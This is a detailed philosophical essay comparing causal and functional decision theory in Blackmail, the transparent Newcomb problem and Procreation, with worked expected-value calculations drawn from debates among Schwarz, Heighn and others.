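People who would refuse do better on average, whatever their reasons. Schwarz relies on this when he proposes giving Donald enough pride to make refusing rational under CDT. He was responding to an argument from evolution. Situations with the structure of Blackmail or the Twin case have probably come up often in our evolutionary history, so one might expect evolution to have favoured the choices that are irrational according to CDT. Schwarz replied that evolution could have changed what we care about instead.

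Suppose that in Heighn's example, submitting also damages Donald's self-respect, which lowers his utility by a further $h$. Paying then has a utility of $-1-h$ and refusing still has a utility of −9, so under CDT he refuses if $h$ is greater than 8. In general, $h$ must be greater than $L-c$ for him to refuse. For Schwarz's $1 demand, the damage to his self-respect must be as bad as losing more than $999,999, so Donald would have to find handing over a single dollar about as bad as being ruined.

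Suppose instead that Donald is vengeful and gets a bonus $v$ from exposing Stormy. He again refuses if $v$ is greater than 8. But if $v$ is greater than 9, he values revenge more than the secret and would be glad to receive the threat. In the $1 case, a vengeful Donald who refuses but would still prefer to be left alone must value revenge at between $999,999 and $1,000,000. Pride needs less fine-tuning, since it can be as strong as you like without making him hope for blackmail.

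Stormy bases her decision on what she predicts Donald would do, so his pride deters her as well as following FDT would. If her accuracy is 0.99, a proud follower of CDT loses 0.09 on average, the same as a follower of FDT. His pride adds no further loss, because he never pays and so never feels the humiliation of paying.

The proud Donald and a follower of FDT act differently when the blackmailer isn't good at predicting. Suppose she threatens everyone she meets, so nobody can deter her. An ordinary follower of CDT pays and loses 1, and so does a follower of FDT. Donald refuses and loses 9, because his pride doesn't depend on whether she foresaw his reaction.

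How much this matters depends on the mixture of blackmailers. Suppose that each person meets one potential blackmailer, that one in five threatens everybody, and that the rest predict with an accuracy of 0.99. With Heighn's costs, the proud Donald loses about 1.87 on average and an ordinary follower of CDT loses about 0.99. A follower of FDT who can tell the two kinds apart pays the indiscriminate blackmailers, refuses the others, and loses only about 0.27. Donald does better than an ordinary follower of CDT only if fewer than about one in ten potential blackmailers is indiscriminate.

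Donald's pride could be more selective, so that he minds submitting only to someone who targeted him because she expected him to submit, and only when such people predict accurately enough. With the right preferences, he would refuse in exactly the cases where FDT recommends refusing. But his designer would first have to work out those cases, using the same comparison of averages that FDT uses, and then build them into his preferences.

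### Has Schwarz changed the problem?

Schwarz replied to the Deep Blue comparison that changing the decision problem was the point. Heighn answered that someone whose chess program plays badly should improve the program. He also thought the changes were ad hoc, since Twinky has to care about her clone's sentence while Donald needs pride or a taste for revenge.

James made a related complaint on Schwarz's blog. He compared the problems to unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on each part of a program. He argued that if you respond to a theory's failing a test by altering the utilities, you give up the distinction between an agent's goals and her strategies, and then you have no standard for comparing decision theories.

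Heighn is right that describing a Donald who cares about something else doesn't tell us how CDT advises a Donald who cares only about the costs stated in the problem. The selfish Donald pays, and people like him do worse on average than refusers if the blackmailer is selective enough, which Schwarz doesn't deny.

But Schwarz was asking what kind of agent to build if you want it to do well for itself, and the comparison with chess is weaker there. Chess programmers commonly make their programs value material, although the rules award no points for it, and the programs win more games as a result. Similarly, an engineer can give Donald a sense of pride and still judge her work by the original costs of 1 and 9. This is consistent with James's standard, which measures success by the utilities in the original problem. The engineer just no longer requires the agent to have the same goals as she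 does.

The charge that the changes are ad hoc has some force. In the Twin case, Schwarz suggests that Twinky should care as much about her clone's sentence as about her own. If the clone stays silent, the two serve a total of two years if Twinky stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, they serve a total of ten years whatever Twinky does. So silence is never worse and sometimes better. But extending the same concern to Stormy would not make Donald want to expose her. As Heighn remarked, a vengeful streak isn't a way of caring about others, so the agent needs both concern and vengefulness, each directed at the right people.

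Human beings do seem to have some such mixture. Schwarz said that Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and the sixth chapter of Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* tell this story well. Skyrms uses evolutionary game theory to study how justice and altruism could have arisen, and where evolution does and doesn't support rational choice. In ultimatum bargaining, one of his topics, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept a tiny offer. But if the proposer expects her to reject an insulting offer out of anger, he has a reason to make a better one, so her anger is useful to her for the same reason that Donald's pride is useful to him.

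*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* traces a general form of this idea to work by Robert Frank from 1987 and 1988. On this view, the evolutionary function of morality is to help us commit to behaviour that would otherwise be irrational. This makes Schwarz's proposal more believable as an account of creatures like us. But it is weaker evidence about decision theories, because a blackmailer avoids people who would refuse, whether out of pride or because they follow FDT, and natural selection would favour both.

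Heighn also objected that a decision theory is seriously flawed if someone can devise a problem that defeats it even after we have adjusted the agent's preferences, and he asked whether anyone would trust such a theory in an artificial superintelligence. Schwarz had already said in his post that the agent he would build, which follows CDT and cares about others, would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whether or not the boxes are transparent. He didn't think this mattered much in designing an agent, because such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours.

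## Do CDT agents end up worse off in the transparent Newcomb problem?

CDT agents end up worse off on average, even if the demon predicts only slightly better than chance, and the gap is far wider than in Blackmail. But this comparison depends on exactly what the demon predicts, and the literature contains two versions of her rule.

### What does the demon predict?

The idea of making both boxes transparent is much older than FDT. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, credit it to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), an early formulation of CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the problem to Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* came out in 2006. Both attributions may be right, since Drescher's version gives the demon a more careful rule.

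Under Schwarz's rule, the demon fills the right-hand box if she predicts that you will one-box. Under Drescher's rule, which Yudkowsky and Soares adopt, she fills it if she predicts that you would one-box if you saw both boxes full, regardless of what you would do if you saw an empty box.

The two rules give the same result for people who would make the same choice whatever they saw. But you see the contents before you choose, so your choice may depend on them. A matcher, for example, one-boxes if the right-hand box is full and takes both boxes if it is empty. If the demon predicts that the matcher will one-box, she fills the box, and the matcher sees the million and one-boxes. If she predicts two-boxing, she leaves the box empty, and the matcher takes both. Either prediction would come true, and Schwarz's rule doesn't determine which one she makes. A contrarian does the opposite, taking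 both boxes if the right-hand box is full and one-boxing if it is empty, so any prediction the demon makes about the contrarian is false.

Here is what an otherwise perfect demon does with each kind of person:

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Schwarz's rule | Drescher's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | Full | Full |
| Two-box | Two-box | Empty | Empty |
| One-box | Two-box (matcher) | Either prediction comes true | Full |
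| Two-box | One-box (contrarian) | Neither prediction comes true | Empty |

Letting the demon make occasional mistakes doesn't help. Under Schwarz's rule she is always right about matchers and never right about contrarians, however well she reads people. So no demon could be 99 per cent accurate about everybody.

MacDermott and colleagues trace the problem with the contrarian to a circularity: the prediction affects your choice by settling what you see, but your choice is also supposed to settle the prediction. They propose that an accurate prediction should depend on your decision rule, which says what you would do for each thing you might see. Drescher's demon uses only the part of that rule that says what you would do if you saw a full box. MacDermott and colleagues also report an earlier solution by Christopher Meacham, who barred people from following policies like the contrarian's.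 That would still allow the matcher's policy, which is more important here because FDT agents are matchers when they face Drescher's demon.

Vladimir Nesov made a related point in a comment on Heighn's reply to Schwarz. He said that Schwarz's wording tacitly excludes unpredictable participants and always makes him think, "What if you flip a coin?" He preferred to say that the million is there if and only if the predictor succeeds in predicting that you would one-box on seeing it. If you leave your choice to a coin, she can't predict that you would one-box, so the box is empty. Nesov added that the two wordings are equivalent if nobody can confuse the predictor. This isn't quite right, because the wordings still give different results for matchers, who don't confuse her.

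Heighn then added a correction to his post after realising that he had analysed Yudkowsky and Soares's wording instead of Schwarz's. He kept the analysis because Schwarz had left his own version relatively unspecified, but stated explicitly that the question was what to do on seeing two full boxes.

### The averages at 99 per cent accuracy

Suppose that, under Drescher's rule, the demon is 99 per cent accurate about what people would do if they saw that the right-hand box was full. She meets 1,000 people who would take only that box and 1,000 who would take both. If the right-hand box is empty, all of them take both, since they would otherwise get nothing.

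Of the one-boxers, 990 find the box full and leave with a million dollars each. The other ten find it empty and take the thousand, so one-boxers get $990,010 on average. Of the two-boxers, ten find the box full and leave with $1,001,000 each. The other 990 find it empty and take the thousand, so two-boxers get $11,000 on average, about a ninetieth of what one-boxers get.

Yudkowsky and Soares do the same calculation from the point of view of a follower of FDT, whom they call Fiona. They write $q$ for the probability that she takes both boxes if the right-hand one is empty. If her procedure tells her to one-box before a full box, her expected payoff is $990,000 + 10q$ dollars. If it tells her to take both, her expected payoff is

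$$0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99q \times 1{,}000 = 10{,}010 + 990q.$$

The paper misprints the $10,010 as "$110,00". A reader who took this for $11,000 would end up with a total of $11,990 when $q$ is 1, instead of the correct $11,000. (MacDermott and colleagues give the same two averages, $990,010 and $11,000, though the working in their footnote omits the extra thousand that a lucky two-boxer takes and strictly comes to $10,990.)

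Heighn's figures, $1,000 for followers of CDT and $1 million for followers of FDT, hold if the demon never makes a mistake. If its predictions are 99 per cent accurate, the gap is nearly as large.

### How good does the demon have to be?

In May 2020 a reader of Schwarz's blog asked how anyone could say which theory does better if the demon is merely good at predicting. One can work this out from her accuracy $p$. The average payoffs by type are

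$$\text{one-boxers: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000\,(1-p),$$

$$\text{two-boxers: } 1{,}001{,}000\,(1-p) + 1{,}000\,p,$$

and they are equal when $1{,}999{,}000\,p = 1{,}000{,}000$, which makes $p$ about 0.5003. If the demon is right more than about 50.03 per cent of the time, one-boxers do better. If she is right less often, FDT recommends taking both boxes too, and the two theories do equally well. With Nozick's opaque box the threshold is 50.05 per cent. It is slightly higher because a one-boxer whom the demon misjudges then goes home with nothing, whereas here she can see that the box is empty and take the thousand.

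So a demon who did only a little better than a coin toss would be good enough. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that the predictor in problems like Newcomb's needn't be much better than random if the stakes are high enough. They suggest that such problems are fairly common, such as when employers predict whether their employees are trustworthy or spouses predict whether their partners will be faithful.

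In Mechanical Blackmail the threshold was 99.9 per cent, although that problem involves the same two sums, $1,000 and $1,000,000. The thresholds differ because the sums have opposite roles. A refuser who is threatened by mistake loses $999,000 more than she would have lost by paying, and her disposition gives her only a better chance of keeping $1,000. A one-boxer who sees a full box gives up $1,000, and her disposition gives her a better chance of getting $1,000,000. So refusers do better on average than payers only if the blackmailer is extremely reliable, while one-boxers do better than two-boxers if the demon has almost any skill at prediction.

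If the right-hand box may hold $m$ and the left-hand box holds $t$, with $t$ less than $m$, one-boxers have the better average if and only if

$$p > \frac{m}{2m - t}.$$

When $t$ is tiny compared with $m$, this is barely above one half. If the left-hand box holds $999,000 instead of a thousand, it rises to about 99.9 per cent, as in Mechanical Blackmail.

Another reader, signing as D, suspected that the huge prize makes one-boxing sound better than it is, and proposed a version with small sums. As Schwarz reconstructed it, Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks him on Friday to give $9 back. She gave him $20 only because she had worked out that Fred, who follows FDT, would return the $9; otherwise she would have given him $10. Fred has the $20 in his wallet, just as the participant can see the million, and according to FDT he should hand over the $9.

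Suppose that Alice predicts Fred's reaction with accuracy $p$, and asks for nothing back if she gave him only $10. People who would return the money then average $11p + 10(1-p)$ dollars, and people who would keep it average $20(1-p) + 10p$. Returning it has the better average only if $p$ is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In this version, FDT's advice sounds odder and also requires a much better predictor than in the original case. D's example therefore makes trouble for FDT only if Alice is that accurate, but it does show how much the original case is easy because of the sums involved.

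A single accuracy figure can mislead here for the same reason as in Blackmail. One-boxers do better as long as the rate at which the demon fills the box for them is more than 1000/999 times the rate for two-boxers. If she fills it for only 2 per cent of one-boxers and 1 per cent of two-boxers, one-boxers still average $20,980 and two-boxers $11,000.

### Comparing people who see the same thing

The averages mix people who see a million dollars in the right-hand box with people who see that it is empty. Schwarz prefers to compare people in the same position, and says that in both cases you fare better if you follow CDT.

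About the full box he is plainly right. A two-boxer leaves with $1,001,000 and a one-boxer with $1,000,000.

He is right about the empty box only if a follower of FDT would leave the thousand behind, and under Drescher's rule she wouldn't. The demon predicts only what you would do if you saw a full box, so its prediction doesn't change when Fiona varies her procedure's output for the input "empty box". She would simply lose a thousand by leaving it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in passing that the correct value of $q$ is 1, meaning that she takes both boxes. A follower of CDT does too, so they get the same amount.

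Schwarz presumably had his own rule in mind. Later in the post he discusses an example in which the right-hand box is empty, and he takes FDT to recommend one-boxing there. This makes some sense under his rule. If people would one-box whatever they saw, the demon can be right about them only by predicting that they will one-box, so she fills the box for 99 per cent of them, and they average $990,000. With matchers, either prediction would be correct, so the rule doesn't settle how often she fills the box. If she fills it for a fraction $s$ of them, they average $1{,}000 + 999{,}000s$ dollars, which is more than $990,000 only if $s$ is above about 0.99. (The contrarian's prospects are equally undefined, so I leave him out.) Unless the demon fills the box for nearly all matchers, a follower of FDT does better on average by being willing to one-box even when the box is empty. In that case one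 in a hundred of them will see an empty box and get nothing, while a follower of CDT in the same position would have had $1,000.

So Schwarz's claim about the empty box is true under his own rule, provided the demon isn't too generous to matchers, and false under Drescher's. This barely affects the averages, since the $1,000 that each unlucky FDT follower leaves behind lowers the average for all FDT followers by only $10.

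Under Drescher's rule, then, the comparison looks like this for 1,000 people of each type:

| What they see | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Full box | 990 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $1,001,000 each |
| Empty box | 10 people, $1,000 each | 990 people, $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,010 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers get as much as one-boxers in one row and more in the other. Yet their average is far lower, because an average also depends on how many people are in each row. If two-boxers found the box full as often as one-boxers do, they would average $991,000, which is $990 more than one-boxers. But they find it full only 1 per cent of the time, which lowers their average by $980,000.

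Statisticians call similar reversals Simpson's paradox. A hospital may save the same share of its severe cases as its neighbour does, and a larger share of its mild ones, yet lose a larger share of its patients overall because most of them arrive with severe conditions. If we knew this, we would compare patients in the same condition instead of preferring the neighbour for its overall figures. Schwarz likewise compares participants who see the same thing.

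However, the analogy fails at one point. Patients don't arrive in worse condition because of how the hospital would treat them, whereas the demon leaves the box empty because of what the two-boxers would do if it were full. The dispositions we are comparing therefore cause the uneven numbers in the table, so we can take those numbers into account when we ask which disposition does better. It remains open whether they bear on what you should do once you have seen the box.

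### EDT takes both boxes too

In the original Newcomb problem, the why-rich argument favours EDT over CDT, because followers of EDT one-box and nearly always become millionaires. EDT loses this advantage when the boxes are transparent. Given that the box is full, EDT assigns $1,001,000 to taking both boxes and $1,000,000 to taking one, exactly as CDT does, so its followers also average $11,000 against a demon who is right 99 per cent of the time. MacDermott and colleagues observe that one can therefore use the why-rich argument against both EDT and CDT.

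In an example that Everitt and colleagues call Newcomb with Looking, the box is opaque but the agent may look inside before choosing. A CDT agent doesn't care whether she looks, since she will take both boxes either way. An EDT agent avoids looking, because she knows she would take both boxes once she saw what was inside. With a demon who is 99 per cent accurate, looking would lower her expected payoff from $990,000 to $11,000. Everitt and colleagues think the winning course is to one-box and be indifferent to looking, which neither theory recommends.

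One-boxing is therefore a different position from EDT, even if people often group the two together. Schwarz recalls in *Binding and Pre-emptive Binding in Newcomb's Problem* that when he taught the original problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers accepted EDT. After some discussion, many of the one-boxers agreed that their reasons applied just as well when both boxes were transparent.

The charge, if sound, is also less about causation than the name "causal decision theory" suggests. MacDermott and colleagues attribute FDT's one-boxing here to its treatment of observations, not to its wider notion of dependence. They call a theory that doesn't condition on observations "updateless". Suppose we keep ordinary causation but have the agent choose a decision rule without first conditioning on what she sees. The demon studied her rule before filling the box, so the rule is one of the ordinary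 causes of what the box contains. The rule of one-boxing if the box is full and taking both boxes if it is empty then has an expected payoff of $990,010. This updateless version of CDT recommends that rule, as does an updateless version of EDT.

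## Do CDT agents end up worse off in Procreation?

In Procreation as Schwarz wrote it, CDT agents end up better off than FDT agents, as Heighn concedes. But he thinks the case is rigged against FDT, and that CDT agents do worse in a fairer version. Whether they do depends on whether we count people who are never born, a question that didn't arise in Blackmail or the transparent Newcomb problem.

### Why Schwarz devised the case

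In Blackmail and the transparent Newcomb problem, FDT recommends the act that an engineer would build into an agent she wanted to do well. Schwarz wanted a case in which FDT's advice and the engineer's choice differ. FDT evaluates an act by what would follow if FDT in general recommended it, rather than by what would follow if this particular agent were disposed to do it, so it counts effects that come through other people who follow FDT. Soares and Benjamin Levinstein say explicitly in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that all instances of a function change together in the scenarios an FDT agent imagines.

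In Procreation, the other instance is the father. He made his decision before his child had any dispositions, and he wasn't trying to predict what she would do. An engineer designing only the child would therefore make her decline to procreate, since this can't affect whether she is born. Fisher's disposition-based rule would presumably also recommend declining. So would EDT, because the child already knows that her father procreated, so declining wouldn't be evidence that he hadn't. Of these theories, only FDT recommends procreating.

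### An example with numbers

Suppose a happy life is worth 10 to the child, a miserable one 1, and never having existed 0. Let $r$ be the probability that her father chose by the same procedure she will use. If he didn't, assume he would have had her anyway.

A follower of FDT first supposes that her procedure outputs "procreate". She then exists and is miserable, which is worth 1. Next she supposes that it outputs "decline". With probability $r$ her father declined too and she was never born, and with probability $1-r$ she exists and is happy. Declining is therefore worth $10(1-r)$, and she procreates if

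$$1 > 10(1-r), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad r > 0.9.$$

A follower of CDT takes her existence as given. Declining is worth 10 and procreating is worth 1, so she declines whatever $r$ is.

An $r$ above 0.9 is a demanding requirement. The father must have followed FDT, and he must have faced a choice so similar that he was applying the procedure to the same question. Hardly any real parents would qualify. But the threshold depends on how bad the child considers non-existence. If a happy life is worth $H$, a miserable one $M$ and non-existence $N$, she procreates when $r$ exceeds $(H-M)/(H-N)$. Lowering $N$ from 0 to −100 reduces the threshold to 9/110, or about 8 per cent. Schwarz says only that there is a "significant probability" that she wouldn't exist, and that she values existing highly. His verdict follows if she values existing highly enough.

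When $r$ is above the threshold, the CDT child gets 10 and the FDT child gets 1. Both exist because their fathers followed FDT and procreated. Schwarz said in January 2019 that he couldn't see even a meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in cases like this.

### Do the two children face the same problem?

Heighn objects that the CDT child and the FDT child face different problems. An anonymous commenter on Schwarz's blog made the same objection in January 2022, writing that the CDT child chooses between a good life and a bad one, while the FDT child chooses between a bad life and none.

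In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn values a life without children at $1,000,000 and a life with them at $100,000, and assumes that the father's decision matches the FDT child's with probability 0.99. The FDT child expects $99,000 from procreating and $10,000 from declining. For the CDT child, he assumes that the father procreated, so she expects $100,000 from procreating and $1,000,000 from declining. (He says that she makes $990,000 more than the FDT child, but on his figures the difference is $901,000.) He concludes that one can't compare the two theories because their probabilities are so different.

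These probabilities differ because Heighn calculates each child's prospects using the theory that child follows, and FDT, unlike CDT, leaves open whether the child was born. The set-up is the same for both children. In each case the father followed FDT and had a child, and he would have done so whichever theory the child grew up to follow.

Heighn's swapped version, in which the father follows CDT, has a similar flaw. He says that an FDT child of such a father declines to procreate and lives happily, while a CDT child almost certainly never exists. But a CDT father declines to procreate whichever theory his child would have followed. Neither child is born unless he procreates by mistake, in which case both exist, decline to procreate, and live happily. The two children therefore do equally well in the swapped version. As long as both have the same father, a CDT child never does worse than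 an FDT child.

A problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do, but this definition doesn't settle whether Procreation is fair. A follower of CDT will say that anyone who declines gets 10. A follower of FDT will say that a CDT child who declines is happy, but that an FDT child who declined would probably never have existed, so the outcome depends on the theory and not just on the act.

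Heighn and omnizoid debated in 2023 whether CDT agents end up worse off in Procreation, but made little progress. Heighn said that Procreation punishes people for following FDT, because if the father is stipulated to follow it, they can't do better than to procreate. Omnizoid replied in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that they could do better by following CDT and remaining child-free. He granted that one can gerrymander a case against any theory, but didn't think this was a problem for the theory. Heighn answered that following CDT "wasn't an option", since the choice was only whether to procreate. Omnizoid's final reply, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, was that people who take his advice do better and people who take Heighn's are miserable. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #5*, Heighn complained that this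 ignored his point and dropped the subject.

The child isn't choosing a theory, as Heighn says, but she can decline to procreate, and she would be happier if she did. Heighn defends Newcomb's problem on the grounds that nobody forces a follower of CDT to two-box, but nobody forces a follower of FDT to procreate either. Heighn could reply that if the child declined, her father would have declined too. That reply relies on FDT's way of comparing options, which a follower of CDT rejects.

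### Procreation*

In Heighn's fairer version, Procreation*, the father followed the same decision theory as the child, whether that was FDT or CDT.

Suppose $r$ is 0.95, and consider 1,000 possible children of each type. All the FDT children are born, procreate, and are miserable, so they average 1. Of the possible CDT children, 950 are never born because their fathers declined to procreate. The other 50 are born anyway, decline to procreate, and get 10 each. The CDT children therefore average 0.5 if we count the unborn at 0, and 10 if we count only those who exist.

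| Case, with $r$ = 0.95 | CDT, counting the unborn at 0 | FDT, counting the unborn at 0 | CDT, among those born | FDT, among those born |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procreation (father follows FDT) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Swapped case (father follows CDT) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Procreation* (father shares the child's theory) | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

FDT comes out ahead only in Procreation*, and only if we count the unborn.

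Even then, it isn't clear that the child's own theory deserves the credit. A CDT child in Procreation* is like the outsider who would gain nothing by becoming as stubborn as the villagers in Blackmail. If she had followed FDT instead, her father would still have followed CDT and would still have declined. The averages differ because Heighn changes the father's theory along with hers. They would matter to an engineer who was designing a whole family, but not to one who was designing only the child. (Natural selection would favour the FDT family too, but it favours anything that makes people have more children.)

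Heighn also changed the wording between versions. In his 2022 reply to Schwarz, the child might not exist if her decision *theory* were to recommend not procreating, whereas in *Defending Functional Decision Theory* she might not exist if *she* were not to procreate. A child who follows CDT can accept the first statement, since a different recommendation might have led her father to act differently, but she will deny the second because her father has already acted. The later description of the case therefore assumes the disputed point.

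### The first ancestor

Some of Schwarz's readers thought that Procreation was impossible. One, whom he addresses as artifax, argued in January 2019 that if the father's decision is guaranteed to match the child's, supposing that she declines to procreate and yet exists is contradictory. Schwarz answered that he hadn't meant any of his cases to involve such guarantees.

Artifax also argued that the family line could never have started. If procreating made the father miserable, he presumably did it because he reasoned about his own father as the child reasons about him. The grandfather must have done the same, and so on back. But the first ancestor had no father whose use of FDT could have prevented his birth, so he had no reason to make himself miserable. He would have declined to procreate, and none of his descendants would exist. In October 2022 James argued more briefly that the father's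 existence didn't depend on the choice in the way the child's does, so he would have chosen not to procreate.

Schwarz replied that the child has reason to believe only that her father faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT can handle this without paradox. He was willing to be corrected about FDT, but he wanted to see someone apply the theory properly, not just talk about "entanglement".

His reply works, as the following example shows. A man has a daughter because he likes children. She follows FDT and would be miserable as a parent. She has strong but misleading evidence that her father was in the same position and followed FDT, so she procreates. Her son has the same kind of evidence about her, and his is accurate. This continues for twenty generations, with one child in each, until somebody is born who likes children. Only the founder's daughter was mistaken about her father. If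 none of the twenty knows which generation they belong to, each should assign probability 1/20 to being the founder's child. Then $r$ is 0.95, so under FDT each of them should procreate.

The first ancestor therefore doesn't make the case incoherent, but he does limit how confident the child can be. If the chain is only ten generations long, $r$ is 0.9 and a follower of FDT is indifferent. If it is any shorter, she declines to procreate.

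Artifax also argued that even without guarantees, FDT does better because it makes you more likely to exist. This is true if we compare the family I described with one whose members all follow CDT. In the CDT family, the founder's daughter lives happily but chooses not to have children, so the line ends with her. But it isn't true of the child in Schwarz's case, whose father followed FDT whatever she does.

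### Can someone who never exists be worse off?

In Procreation*, the FDT family contains twenty miserable people, who get 1 each, and the CDT family contains one happy person, who gets 10. Averaged over the twenty people who might have lived, this is 1 for the FDT family and 0.5 for the CDT family. Followers of CDT therefore end up worse off only if we count the nineteen people who were never born.

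In Blackmail and the transparent Newcomb problem, the people who are supposed to have lost out all exist. A payer has lost money she could have kept by being a refuser, and a two-boxer with $1,000 could have been a millionaire. But in Procreation, someone whose father declined to have her is neither well nor badly off, because she doesn't exist. If being worse off requires having a level of well-being, nobody in the CDT family is worse off than anybody in the FDT family.

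One can still defend counting the unborn as having a utility of 0. A utility function ranks outcomes, and people can rank outcomes in which they don't exist, as they do when they write wills. Schwarz's child ranks a miserable life above never having existed, and the 0 may just represent this preference. *You're in Newcomb's Box*, a 2011 LessWrong essay about an earlier, related case, mentions people who would hate to cease existing but wouldn't mind never having existed. The essay suggests that most of us probably do mind, and prefer a universe that includes us.

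But if the 0 represents a preference, we have to ask whose it is. The founder's daughter is the only follower of CDT in the family who ever has any preferences, and she gets the outcome she ranks first. The others never exist. They would have preferred to exist if they had existed, but counting that against CDT means giving weight to preferences that nobody ever has.

A reader of *Defending Functional Decision Theory* similarly objected to Heighn that "you already exist!" In this reader's view, FDT beats CDT in Procreation* only if you care about how many branches of reality you exist in, which is arguably a matter of preference. Heighn answered that the child's procedure runs first in her father, and runs again in her only if its output was "procreate". He therefore found the question "Should I procreate?" slightly misleading, because the person it concerns may not exist. He thought that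 if we assume she exists and must decide as her father did, there isn't much left to decide.

This last remark is correct only if the match is certain. At $r$ = 0.95 the child still has a decision to make, and a CDT child who knows the set-up can work out that she is one of the exceptions, since otherwise she would not have been born. Heighn's point that the procedure runs twice explains FDT's advice, but not why a run that never takes place should count as a loss to somebody.

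### Creators who predict

Heighn would have a better case if the father were a predictor. In *You're in Newcomb's Box*, a god called Prometheus looks through blueprints for human embryos and creates only those he expects to grow into people who will take one box when offered two, each containing $100. Here your own disposition does affect whether you are born. An engineer drawing up a single blueprint who wanted Prometheus to use it would design a one-boxer.

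Omnizoid proposed a similar case in the 2023 debate, and Heighn revised it. A creator who predicts almost perfectly makes only people he expects to cut off their own legs. These people would rather live with legs than without them, but would rather live without legs than not exist. Heighn accepted that followers of FDT would cut off their legs. Omnizoid objected that you make decisions only after you exist, when your existence is already certain. Heighn replied that if the creator ran your decision procedure to predict you, then that procedure also made the decision before you existed.

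These cases avoid the problem with the stubborn village, but the unborn are as hard to count as before. Everyone who exists and would keep their legs has them. One commenter on the 2011 essay imagined that Prometheus creates people who he predicts will mutilate themselves rather than take a million dollars. If Prometheus is right 99.99 per cent of the time, the commenter said, there may be 10,000 self-mutilators for every person who takes the money, but "I already know I'm like me".

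Another commenter said that since you exist, you know that your parents had children, so you can ignore their choice. Someone replied that this reasoning would also lead you to take both boxes in any transparent Newcomb problem. The reply is right about what CDT advises, since in both cases CDT starts from what the agent already knows. But the payoffs differ, because the two-boxers who find an empty box are real people who get $1,000 each, and Procreation has no one in that position.

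The charge that CDT fails Procreation is therefore much weaker than the same charge about the other two problems. In Schwarz's version, the charge's first premise, that followers of CDT get less, is false. In Heighn's version, the premise is true only if we count the unborn, and only because we have given the two children different fathers. But Schwarz can't infer from the payoffs alone that FDT's advice is wrong, since that would be the kind of why-rich argument he rejects when people use it against CDT. He can say that followers of FDT sometimes do worse than followers of CDT, unless FDT's defenders can find a reason to exclude this case that doesn't already assume FDT.

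## Does it matter that FDT agents rarely reach the situations in which they lose?

Once a threat has arrived or a full box is in view, followers of CDT do better than followers of FDT. FDT's defenders often reply that followers of FDT hardly ever receive the threat and followers of CDT hardly ever see the full box, and neither ever happens if the predictor is perfect.

### If the predictor is never wrong

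The commenter whom Schwarz calls artifax gave the most radical version of this reply in January 2019. Artifax claimed that nearly all of Schwarz's examples in which CDT agents do better are logically impossible, while the examples in which FDT agents do better are not. (The exception was an environment that punishes people for following FDT. Artifax thought that no decision theory could do anything about that.)

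A blackmailer who never makes a mistake threatens only people who will pay. Followers of FDT won't pay, so she never threatens them, and the FDT agent who refuses and is ruined doesn't exist. In the transparent Newcomb problem, a perfect demon leaves the right-hand box empty for every follower of CDT. If we suppose that one of them sees a million dollars there anyway, we can prove from what she sees that she would get a million by one-boxing. But we can also prove that she would get nothing by one-boxing, because the demon foresaw that she would two-box and so must have left the box empty. Artifax concluded that in this imaginary case a million and nothing are the same amount.

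This is a good reply to anyone who defends CDT by comparing people who see the same thing. If the demon predicts perfectly, everyone who sees a full box is a one-boxer. Nobody leaves with $1,001,000, so a defender of CDT can't point to anyone who did better by two-boxing.

But it doesn't show that CDT's advice is wrong. Everyone who receives a threat from a perfect blackmailer will pay, but we can still ask whether they should. Artifax granted that being certain you won't follow FDT doesn't prevent you from following it. The contradiction also arises as soon as we put a CDT agent in front of a full box, before she chooses, so it can't count against one choice more than the other. Artifax's derivation yields both that she should one-box and that she should two-box.

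Yudkowsky and Soares make the related complaint that CDT agents imagine perfect predictors failing at exactly the moment of their own choice. Someone who sees the million and asks what she would get by taking both boxes has to imagine that the demon made a mistake. Whether the complaint succeeds depends on what "perfect" means. If the demon merely never makes a mistake, a scenario containing one is false but possible, and people consider such scenarios whenever they think about an option they won't take. If it is logically impossible for the demon to make a mistake, CDT requires the agent to evaluate an impossibility, which is what Schwarz objects to in FDT.

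### If the predictor is sometimes wrong

As Schwarz replied, his predictors are fallible, so there is no contradiction. If someone who would refuse receives a threat, that means only that the blackmailer misjudged her. This happened to nine of the 10,000 refusers in the example.

Artifax had anticipated this, and said that even if the predictors are fallible, the situations in which CDT does better are less likely than those in which FDT does better, so FDT has the higher average payoff. Rarity alone doesn't guarantee a higher average, because the size of the losses matters too. But artifax is right if the predictor is accurate enough for the stakes, and Schwarz agrees.

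Schwarz objects that the averages are no use to someone who knows that she is one of the nine. The other 9,991 refusers did well, but she can't join them by refusing now, and they won't receive letters if she pays. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he wrote. In 2020 he added that how you came to face a choice usually doesn't affect what you should do.

### Before or after the observation?

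In Mechanical Blackmail, before a person knows whether a letter will come, she can expect to lose $900 if she would refuse to pay and $1,000 if she would pay. Once she has the letter, refusing costs $1,000,000 and paying still costs $1,000. The only difference is that the probability of a letter for someone who would refuse has risen from 0.0009 to 1.

Both sides accept both calculations but disagree about which one should guide someone who is holding the letter. CDT uses the probabilities she has after receiving the letter, and FDT uses those from before she received it.

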